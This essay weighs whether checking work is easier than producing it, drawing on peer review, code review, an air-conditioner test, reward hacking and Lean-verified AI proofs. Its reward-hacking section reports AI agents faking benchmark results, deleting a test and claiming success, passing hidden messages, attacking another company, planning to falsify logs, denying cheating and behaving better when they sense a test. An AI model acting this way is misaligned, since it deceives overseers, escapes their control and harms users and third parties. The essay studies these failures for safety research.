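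Leike's other figure is weaker still. He writes that the committees agreed 94% of the time on accepting papers as "orals" and "spotlights", the few papers that the conference highlights. But nearly all of this agreement is on papers that neither committee chose. One committee chose 29 papers and the other 25, with only three in common. Two committees that each picked about 3% of the papers at random would also agree on about 94%, but they would have only about one choice in common, so the real committees did slightly better than chance.

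The 2014 conference ran a smaller version of the experiment, in which committees disagreed on 25.9% of 166 papers. The organisers' later paper, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), concludes that about half the accepted papers in each year would have changed if the review process had been run again. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in reviews at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, and checks its method against both experiments. With three reviewers per committee, its simulation reproduces the disagreement found in 2021.

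Some of the disagreement is harmless. When the organisers excluded papers that a committee had marked as borderline, the disagreement rate fell to 16%. But even perfect agreement would be little evidence that reviewers catch flaws, since two committees that miss the same flaw agree with each other. Suppose a paper has a fatal error, and each committee independently has a 5% chance of noticing it. They would reach the same verdict about 90% of the time, and that verdict would nearly always be wrong. If each had a 50% chance, they would catch far more errors but agree only half the time.

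The experiment offers a little evidence about detection. In some cases, one committee found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or close earlier work that the other had missed. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, each for what they considered a fatal flaw. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference accepted both papers on conditions the committees set together. These cases show that a committee can miss a fatal flaw, but not how often both committees missed one.

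Afterwards, the organisers let senior reviewers who had handled a disputed paper read the other committee's reviews. In only 7% of responses did the reviewer say that the other committee had been right, while in 45% they stood by their own decision and in 48% they called the paper borderline. This is limited evidence against the idea that people can recognise the right answer once they are shown it, because many of the disputes were about how valuable a paper was, which nobody can settle by pointing to a line in a proof. The responses also covered fewer than half of the disputed papers.

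### Reviewing code

Security flaws in software are a cleaner test, because an attacker can either exploit one or not. Anne Edmundson and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. The developers found an average of 2.33, about a third, close to the result for medical reviewers, and none found all seven. More experienced developers were not reliably better, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones.

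In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Larissa Braz and colleagues had 146 people review code that accepted a user's input without checking it properly, a common and well-understood mistake. The researchers then told those who had missed it that the code contained a vulnerability. Many of them then found it, but 60 of the 146 still did not. In a later experiment by Braz and colleagues with 150 participants, asking reviewers to concentrate on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Also giving them a security checklist brought no significant further improvement.

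These experiments don't test whether reviewers can recognize an error once it is shown to them, because after this kind of warning they still have to find the error themselves. Those who missed it might have recognized it if someone had pointed to the line.

Christiano accepts that reviewers are bad at finding flaws. He wrote that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can put all their effort into hiding one flaw while the defender has to spread theirs over the whole program. But if another AI system finds the flaw, people only have to check its claim, which he thinks is quite easy in practice if the claim is correct. He asked for a counterexample, in which a software vulnerability is really hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out.

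### Code written to deceive

Wentworth answered that people would not usually notice such counterexamples if they existed. Even if someone presented one, it would presumably be hard to verify that it was a counterexample. So the fact that nobody has produced any is very weak evidence that they are rare.

Christiano replied that some flaws are harder to understand than others. Researchers can look for flaws that take an hour, 10 hours or 100 hours to recognise, and for flaws that only an expert can follow. If flaws beyond anyone's understanding were common, flaws that are merely very hard to understand should also be common. He also pointed out that software allows a direct test. If Alice claims that a program is vulnerable and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can show that she is right by attacking the program.

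As evidence for his own view, he cited the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers competed to write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. The 2008 contest asked for a program that blacks out a rectangle in an image, as someone might black out a name in a scanned document. The program also had to let an accomplice recover some of what was underneath.

John Meacham's winning entry used an image format that stores colours as decimal numbers, from 0 for dark to 255 for bright. His program replaced each digit in the rectangle with 0, where it should have replaced each whole number. A white pixel's 255 became 000, while a black pixel's 0 stayed 0. Image viewers treat both as zero, so the rectangle looked completely black, but anyone who opened the file as text could see which numbers had three digits. For black print on white paper, that is enough to reconstruct the words.

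A reviewer who isn't looking for a trick sees code that writes zeros, as the program is supposed to do. But someone who is told about the digits can understand the problem without knowing C. Christiano said that laypeople could recognise the attacks in the entries he had looked at fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. He had not seen any attack that took a lot of expertise or time to recognise as plausible.

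Contest entries are a biased sample, though, because they are short and an entrant who wants to win needs a trick that the judges can appreciate. Some entries are also harder for a reader to check. Linus Åkesson's winning entry from 2015 compared radiation measurements for a nuclear disarmament inspection. Two of its files used the same name for number types of different sizes, so one file misread the numbers that the other had prepared. A layperson can follow this explanation but has to run the code or trust a programmer to know that it is correct.

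A case from cryptography comes closer to what Christiano asked for. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out a possible backdoor in Dual EC, an American standard for generating random numbers. Whoever chose two of its constants could also hold a secret number that would let them predict its output. Experts could quickly see that such a backdoor was possible. But outsiders had no feasible way to calculate the secret number, so they couldn't run the attack on the standard's constants or find out whether anybody else could. The standards agency withdrew Dual EC only in 2014, after leaked government documents strengthened the suspicion. By Christiano's test, this was an easy flaw because people recognised a plausible attack, although recognising it wasn't enough to get the flaw removed.

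Wentworth also cited juries, which he called notoriously unreliable, as evidence that one lawyer can point out a real problem in another's case and still fail to get an ordinary person to see it. Another commenter objected that juries may get things wrong for other reasons, such as misunderstanding the legal criteria or ignoring them. The human debates about science-fiction stories are better evidence on this point, because the researchers reviewed them for clear arguments that the judge had missed.

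Leike points out in his essay that running the attack isn't always safe. If people fear that an AI system has written code that could break out of its test environment, they have to review the code before they can safely run it. Leike thinks that rewriting such code from scratch might be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it, which would make checking harder than producing.

### Old bugs and new searchers

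By 2026, AI systems were finding flaws that human reviewers had missed for decades. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code for security. The bug let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

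The 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD was much harder to find than to confirm. Anthropic ran its search about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Once the model had described the bug, the developers could confirm it by sending the right data to a test machine and watching the machine crash.

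This fits Christiano's expectation well, because people who had failed to find a flaw for 27 years could confirm it once they were shown it. But bugs that cause crashes are unusually easy to confirm. Anthropic concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory partly because standard tools can separate real errors from imagined ones.

AI systems also report flaws that don't exist. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, ended its payments for vulnerability reports in January 2026. Fewer than one in twenty of the reports curl received in 2025 described a real vulnerability, and many of the rest were plausible text written by AI systems. Volunteers had to spend time refuting each false report. Requiring a working attack with every report would save much of that time, but only for flaws that an attack can demonstrate.

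### One hose or two

Leike cites consumer products as evidence that evaluation is easy, since comparing smartphones is far easier than building a better one. He makes an exception for products such as nutritional supplements, which buyers can't assess without a laboratory. Wentworth made the most detailed argument about everyday checking in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022), using a portable air conditioner that averaged 4.7 out of 5 stars on Amazon. Wentworth argued that most buyers had failed to notice that its single hose was a major problem.

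An air conditioner moves heat from indoor air to outdoor air. A portable unit with two hoses draws in outdoor air through one, heats it and blows it back out through the other, so the indoor air stays indoors. A unit with one hose draws in only indoor air, cools some of it for the room, and heats the rest and blows it out of the window. This lowers the pressure in the room slightly, so an equal amount of air leaks in from elsewhere, and on a hot day that air is warm. People notice the cool air coming from the machine but don't realize that the machine also causes the warm air to leak in.

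The unit still cools the room, because the air it blows out is hotter than the air that leaks in. Christiano estimated the share of the cooling lost in this way as

(outside temperature − inside temperature) / (exhaust temperature − inside temperature).

If it is 90°F outside and 80°F inside, and the exhaust is at 130°F, the loss is 10/50, or a fifth. If the exhaust is only at 100°F, the loss is 10/20, or half, because the machine has to throw out more air to remove the same amount of heat. A second hose would then double the cooling.

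Christiano expected a loss of 25–30%, in line with official efficiency ratings and a comparison by the product-testing site Wirecutter. Wentworth distrusted both sources. He found that Wirecutter had measured temperatures only within six feet of the unit. The official ratings gave 80% of the weight to conditions in which it was just 3°F hotter outside than inside, when leaking air does little harm. If he was right, both buyers and the people whose job was to check for the problem had missed it.

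Wentworth then used *Preregistration* (2022) to announce a test of his own air conditioner before running it, so that nobody could adjust the predictions afterwards. He was about 90% confident that two hoses would keep the room at least 50% further below the outdoor temperature than one hose would, and his median guess was that they would keep it twice as far below. Christiano's figure for the loss from using one hose implied a gain of 33–43%.

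*Preregistration* also explains why alignment researchers cared. If many serious problems persist because people don't notice them, fatal problems with AI may persist too, and the researchers may miss them. If people usually notice and fix major problems, gradual improvement looks more promising.

Wentworth built a second hose from cardboard, hung thermometers around a bedroom and ran the unit while it was mostly 85–88°F outside. He reported in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* that both predictions were wrong. By the measure he had announced, the second hose improved cooling by 10% with the fan on low and 19% on high.

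He then noticed that the room stayed 13.1°F cooler than the outdoors even with the air conditioner off, probably because of cooler rooms next door, so most of the cooling he had measured did not come from the machine. Comparing the room with its own temperature when the unit was off gave a gain of about double. A commenter thought the figures should be different, since subtracting 13.1°F from the original measurements gives a smaller gain. The table shows all three calculations for the high fan setting.

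| Method | One hose | Two hoses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees below the outdoor temperature, as announced | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| Degrees below the room's temperature with the unit off | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | 96% |
| Degrees below the outdoor temperature, minus 13.1°F | 5.6°F | 9.1°F | 63% |

The last two rows differ because the outdoor temperature had dropped to 82°F by the time Wentworth ran the test with the unit off. Wentworth didn't correct for that drop. The commenter did, by assuming that the room would have stayed 13.1°F below the outdoor temperature on the hotter afternoon too. Another commenter pointed out that a building takes about a day to adjust to a change in temperature, so each test should have lasted longer than a day. Wentworth's tests lasted about an hour, and we can't tell from his data which figure is closest.

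Wentworth concluded that two hoses probably work about twice as well as one. Christiano's formula gave roughly the same result with the measured exhaust temperature of 98–100°F. A hose costs about $20 and the whole unit $300–500, so Wentworth still thought buyers would want a second hose if they understood the problem. He admitted that he had replaced the analysis he had announced with one that agreed with him, and worried slightly that he was avoiding evidence against his view.

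Christiano stood by his estimate of a 25–30% loss for a typical home and called Wentworth's original language hyperbolic for an effect of that size. He had found two errors in the estimate, which happened to cancel out. He had assumed that the exhaust was hotter than it was, and he had overlooked a point about air leakage that roughly halves the loss. He later raised his estimate to 35–40% because removing moisture from the incoming air also takes energy. He thought he would have found the point about leakage himself with a few hours' work, but he understood it soon after a commenter raised it. He connected this with his view that verification is easier than generation.

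Other commenters doubted that buyers were making a mistake. An engineer who had designed consumer products noted that the one-hose unit cooled the room to about 66°F, which is colder than many people want. Another commenter searched a large Dutch retailer and found that only three of its 694 models had two hoses. In a country where people need an air conditioner for a few days a year, a cheap, inefficient one may be a sensible purchase.

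The test is only loosely relevant to alignment. Wentworth had said in advance that he picked the example because it suited his argument, so being right about it would not be strong evidence for his general view. The air conditioner's makers also did not need to fool anyone who looked closely, since the product's photograph shows the single hose. The test measured how much difference a hose makes, but the dispute was about whether people recognise a flaw. A direct test would explain the flaw to buyers and see how many would pay another $20. One commenter had in effect already taken this test by buying a one-hose unit while knowing about two-hose units and why they should work better.

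## Exploits that trained systems have found in their objectives

Since at least 2016, developers have trained systems to maximise a score and then looked at how the systems got it. This is close to the show-and-judge test, except that the systems acted instead of only describing an outcome. Two early cases support opposite conclusions.

### A boat and a hand

Players of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to earn these points. It found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

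Anyone who watches the boat can see that it isn't racing, but someone who saw only the score would think the agent raced better than people. OpenAI had put the game in an internal benchmark of racing games because it assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

A robot trained on human judgement learned to fool the people judging it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on human judgement instead of a written score. People compared pairs of short video clips and said which behaviour was better, a model learned to predict their choices, and the agent learned to do what the model predicted people would like. One agent learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. But OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a robot meant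 to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The evaluators saw flat video, in which a hand in front of a ball looks much like a hand around it. They knew what a failed grasp was, but the clips didn't show enough for them to recognise one. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help them judge depth. OpenAI doesn't say how the researchers noticed the trick, which they had to do before they could know that the evaluators needed this help.

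Training rewarded whatever looked like grasping, so the robot did not need to intend to deceive anyone. Similarly, training later rewarded the mathematics solver that learned to impersonate its judge.

### Frontier models and their tests

Language models that write and run code also exploit their objectives, which researchers call *reward hacking*. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, describes several examples by OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring program's data and returned it. The code also disabled a step that the timer depended on, so the program seemed to run almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that any answer matched the right one.

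Both tricks are easy to follow once someone points to the lines, especially because o3 described them openly. On tasks with open-ended scores, METR's staff found cheating by reading the runs that scored implausibly well. On the many tasks with capped scores, where a cheat looks the same as an honest success, METR had a second model flag suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms, and people reviewed the flagged runs. METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on its larger set of tasks, but in every run on one research task.

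METR says that reviewers sometimes needed to know the task well and read the code carefully to confirm an exploit, because a high score can come from either a clever optimisation or a brittle hack.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a much larger case in which OpenAI's models exploited an internal software-management system for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. OpenAI didn't know about this until the activity crashed a system in early July 2026. The company patched the flaws and continued training. Days later, the agents found another way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks.

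METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the attack on another company. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how a hacking benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of AI. They left much of the analysis to AI agents that they considered often unreliable, because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts. A small part of the activity was missing from their data. Anybody can see that attacking another company is bad, but finding out what the agents had done and why took far more work.

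### Answers, reports and records

An outcome may not reveal an exploit. Rogero cites an audit in which Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max trying to fix real software problems. An AI auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A copied fix works as well as an original one, so to detect copying, a judge needs a record of how the model arrived at the fix.

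Users often see only the agent's own summary of its work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce, found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. A similar share involved serious attempts to avoid monitoring. One agent that had to update a set of tests couldn't get one of them to work, so it deleted the test and reported the whole job as done. Its private reasoning mentioned the deletion. A user who trusted the summary would not have looked for the missing test, though comparing the old and new files would have revealed it quickly.

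Agents may even tamper with the records of their actions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face researched how to fake, edit or delete these records because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check them, and they built working prototypes for faking some of them. METR's broader catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, is more reassuring on this point. It lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs.

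Other exploits are visible only to a judge who looks at many outcomes. Rogero describes a reward model that OpenAI trained to favour a "nerdy" personality. It turned out to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and later models that learned from those answers became fixated on goblins. A judge who read a single answer would have had no reason to reject it, because one mention of a goblin is harmless.

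### Patches that pass the tests

Open-source software lets us compare a score with a human judge. Automatic tests check whether a patch works, and then the maintainers, who will be responsible for the code, decide whether to accept it. In a 2026 study, METR asked maintainers to review AI-written patches that had passed the tests of a popular benchmark. They would have rejected about half of these patches, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

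Many of the rejected patches were not really exploits. Some were poor code, and the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to respond to comments. The result suggests that experienced people catch a lot that a fixed set of tests misses, but it can't show how many of the patches they would have accepted contained flaws they also missed.

The tricks that models use on performance benchmarks look more deliberate. GSO is a benchmark in which models must make existing software run faster. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that models interfered with the measuring code, tuned programs to the test inputs and removed features to fake a gain. In response, the researchers wrote a rubric that penalises these tricks. A missing feature is easy to confirm, but someone must first think to check for it.

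### How often judges notice

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested how well automatic methods detect reward hacking in programming tasks where agents could easily cheat by writing the expected answers into the code or editing the tests. It compared three methods with human review: AI judges, hidden extra tests and a check for edited files. The AI judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little. This fits the claim that exploits are easy to recognise, though a case counts as unambiguous partly because people readily agree on it.

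METR's two methods did less well when it compared them on runs by an older Claude model. Together they found five real cases of cheating, of which the AI monitor caught four and the search for high scores caught three. METR called its monitor crude and thought a much better one was feasible. Screening also has limits outside code. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

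Asking a system whether it cheated is not a reliable way to judge its work. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its exploits followed the user's intention, o3 answered no every time, but on some other tasks it reliably defended its cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models UK AISI tested on hacking tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The Chinese journalist 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives cheating rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and adds that reading the models' reasoning also missed some cases.

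In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

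The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. The margins of error are wide, running from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. A program can check whether an agent altered a scorer, but deciding whether an agent undermined its goal requires a judgment about what the goal was. A low rate therefore means that the agent rarely did anything the test counts as cheating.

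Good behaviour in a test may also mean that the agent recognised the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a few days' work, but if they hold up, people who test such a model will see better behaviour than its users do.

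### After an exploit is caught

The show-and-judge test assumes that a rejected exploit leads to a better objective. METR warns against the easier response of penalising the model whenever a monitor catches it cheating. This discourages cheating somewhat, but it also rewards any cheating the monitor misses. METR cites experiments in which models under strong pressure of this kind learned to evade the monitor. METR prefers to patch the flaw in the scoring program that made the exploit possible.

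Rejected exploits can also spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 AI agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most copied one labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If proposers can read the verdicts on earlier proposals, they may copy rejected exploits until someone repairs the objective.

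### What a list of known exploits leaves out

People eventually understood every exploit described here, but this doesn't show that people can understand any exploit once someone shows it to them, because an exploit that nobody could recognise would never have made the list. Wentworth makes the same point about software flaws.

Suppose AI systems have produced 1,000 exploits and people would recognise only 900 of them, even with a good explanation. Every exploit on the list would come from those 900. If people could recognise all 1,000, the list would look much the same.

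METR's procedure would count the other 100 as false alarms, because it does so whenever its monitor flags a run and the human reviewers see nothing wrong. Some of those alarms might be correct. While looking for cheating by Fable 5.2, peralice nearly dismissed a correct warning. An automatic grader had marked some runs as cheating, but the model's explanations were so reasonable that peralice at first took the marks for bugs in the grader. On closer inspection, Fable 5.2 had given numbers slightly different from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered.

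Public lists can also miss incidents that users don't notice or companies don't report. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user-reported incidents, and its classifier labels only 15 of them as hidden backdoors. That number would be small whether hidden backdoors were rare or just well hidden. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents than those in its catalogue. METR began the catalogue for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and it let companies participating in the report redact details or withdraw without an announcement.

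The list is still useful because, by Christiano's argument about software flaws, the difficulty of the known cases is a clue to how many others are beyond understanding. The known exploits could have been hard to recognise, but most were easy. The boat's exploit takes a moment to recognise, while the Hugging Face attack took days of expert work.

But that range also depends on how much effort people are willing to put into investigating. Three experts will spend days on an incident in which one company's agents hacked another company, but hardly anyone will spend that long on a single suspicious test run. An exploit that needs that much attention will therefore usually be recorded as a success or a false alarm. This makes the shortage of difficult cases weaker evidence than it looks. METR also expects cheating to become harder to tell from intended behaviour as models improve.

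### Planted exploits and second looks

One way to correct for this is to plant the exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known exploits into an existing set of programming tasks so that a program can tell whenever an agent uses one. The count therefore doesn't depend on reviewers recognising the cheating. Researchers could show human judges recordings of these runs, first without comment and then with an explanation of the exploit. The number of cases that judges still accepted after the explanation would measure the failure that a list of known exploits can't contain.

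But people can plant only the exploits they think of, and those tend to be easy ones. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a program that directs coding agents to look for ways to score well on a benchmark without doing the intended task. Eight kinds of flaw that have caused trouble before guide the search. This applies the show-and-judge test to benchmarks. It can turn up exploits that the designers didn't imagine, but someone still has to confirm that each one is an exploit.

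Another remedy is to recheck results that people have already accepted. The American standards agency NIST reports that its centre for testing AI systems searched records of old evaluations and found cheating. People confirmed each case of successful cheating, and the centre warns that its search may have missed others. Cursor's audit similarly rechecked solutions that a benchmark had counted as successes. If a recheck is right, the share of accepted results that it overturns is a minimum for the original rate of false acceptance.

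Two imperfect searches can also give a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. In METR's comparison, the AI monitor found two of the three cases that the search for high scores had found. If the monitor catches two thirds of all cases, the four it found imply a total of about six, one more than the five METR knew of. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The numbers are tiny, and the method assumes that a case missed by one search is no more likely to be missed by the other. It also can't count exploits that the reviewers would fail to recognise, since those would look like false alarms in both searches.

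Sometimes people can discover an exploit from its consequences but not from the output itself. Rogero recounts a study by Zech and colleagues of models that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models had learned to identify scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, which improved their accuracy without any understanding of the disease. Nobody could have detected this from a single diagnosis. The researchers found out when they compared the models' answers on unfamiliar scans with the patients' actual conditions and saw that the models did much worse.

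## AI-written mathematical proofs and how they were checked

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that checking is easier than producing. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI system, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A day later, mathematicians and programmers who had not read the proof certified that it was correct.

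The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function takes complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. If true, the conjecture would give the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

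*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes how Alpöge posted a four-page note and the source code of a proof in the computer-checked language Lean, instead of writing a paper. The code was 17 million lines long, so reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months.

### How a program checks what nobody has read

Every proof in Lean has to pass a small program called the *kernel*. The kernel should reject a bad proof whether a person or an AI system wrote it, even if the rest of the software is full of mistakes.

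The kernel treats a proof as an object built from parts, and a statement as a description of the object needed to prove it. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair, with a proof of P followed by a proof of Q. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. So to prove "if P and Q, then Q and P", we can write a function that takes a pair and swaps its two parts. The kernel checks that the result is a proof of Q followed by a proof of P, and this check is the same whatever P and Q are about. If we forget to swap the parts, the result has a proof of P where the statement requires a proof of Q, so the kernel rejects the function.

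A long proof consists of many such steps, each depending only on parts that the kernel has already accepted. A longer proof therefore takes more time to check but is no harder to check. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the full proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes when exported in a form that other programs can read. This file is a witness, like the guest list that meets every condition. One independent checker went through it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64.

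Until recently, mathematicians rarely used such checkers because translating a proof into formal code took so much work. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), he estimates that formalising that proof took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code.

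### What people still had to trust

If the kernel works, code it accepts proves a certain statement from certain axioms. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published eight days before Alpöge's proof, explains what to ask before relying on AI-written Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' certificate, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers those questions one by one.

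They began with the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a definition that experts had vetted. Under that definition, the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. An error in a detail like this could change what the theorem means.

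The community then put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the proof byte for byte with the official copies and found them identical, which rules out an unnoticed change to a Mathlib definition.

The axioms were easier to check. Adding the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom makes it provable in one line, so checkers list every axiom that a proof depends on. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) found only the three standard axioms that Lean users routinely accept.

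The kernel was a more serious worry. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel, and that the old nanoda had an unrelated bug that let the same proof through. Three days after publication, another programmer reduced the false proof to its core and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour.

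People understood this exploit quickly once someone had isolated it. They also had a strong reason to check the proof, because a sudden answer to the Collatz conjecture is news. A false proof of an obscure lemma might have gone unexamined for much longer.

Lawrence Paulson, who helped build the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported some. A researcher at OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to search for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught every one the AI found. Because the researcher was looking for bugs, these cases don't show how often a second checker catches an error for an ordinary user, but they do show that an error is less likely to get past two checkers than one.

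Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with proofs of their own reliability. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. Claude also proved that con-leche accepts only proofs that make sense in ordinary set theory. The official kernel checked that proof, so the reasoning is slightly circular, but a false proof would now have to get past several programs written in different languages.

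People ran these checkers on the exported file of the Riemann hypothesis proof, where malicious code hidden in the original source could have no effect. The versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron that came with Lean at first gave no verdict on the proof, because it used a feature they didn't support. A newer version of con-leche accepted it. Human judges should also withhold a verdict when work is unclear, as the older checkers did with a feature they couldn't handle.

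Agents have cheated many of the scoring programs described in the previous section without being asked. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent try to cheat by exploiting a bug in Lean, except when someone told it to. He supervised the work on con-leche, so he is well placed to know, but he also reports that powerful AI models have become very good at finding such bugs.

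On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the proof about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein checked it the next day. All six kernels accepted it after a five-hour run, and the theorems were identical to the originals.

Even so, nobody has yet written a complete account of the Riemann hypothesis proof for human readers. Rubinstein's working guide, written with the help of three AI systems, was 265 pages long in its second draft. It reduced the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions, proved none of them outright, and relied on the Lean code for the rest. People therefore know that the hypothesis is true but can't explain why. A judge who can use a proof checker can safely accept work far beyond their understanding.

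### Proofs in ordinary language

Most AI-written proofs in early 2026 were in ordinary prose, so experts had to read them to check them. In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof* (2026), a set of ten questions from their own research, and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Their own proofs were each at most five pages long. In their own tests, AI systems produced a confident proof for every question, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American.

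OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same questions and posted its attempts on 14 February. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says the company first thought its proof for the second problem was probably correct. By 20 February, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, it had concluded that the proof was wrong. It still thought at least five others had "a high chance of being correct", and several more were under review. Experts were therefore less certain about a handful of short arguments after six days than the Lean community was about 17 million lines after one day.

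*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a more formal test that the organisers ran in June. Four AI systems produced 39 solutions to ten new problems. Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days to assess them, with two or three referees for each solution. For seven of the ten problems, the editors rated at least one solution as flawless or needing only minor revisions.

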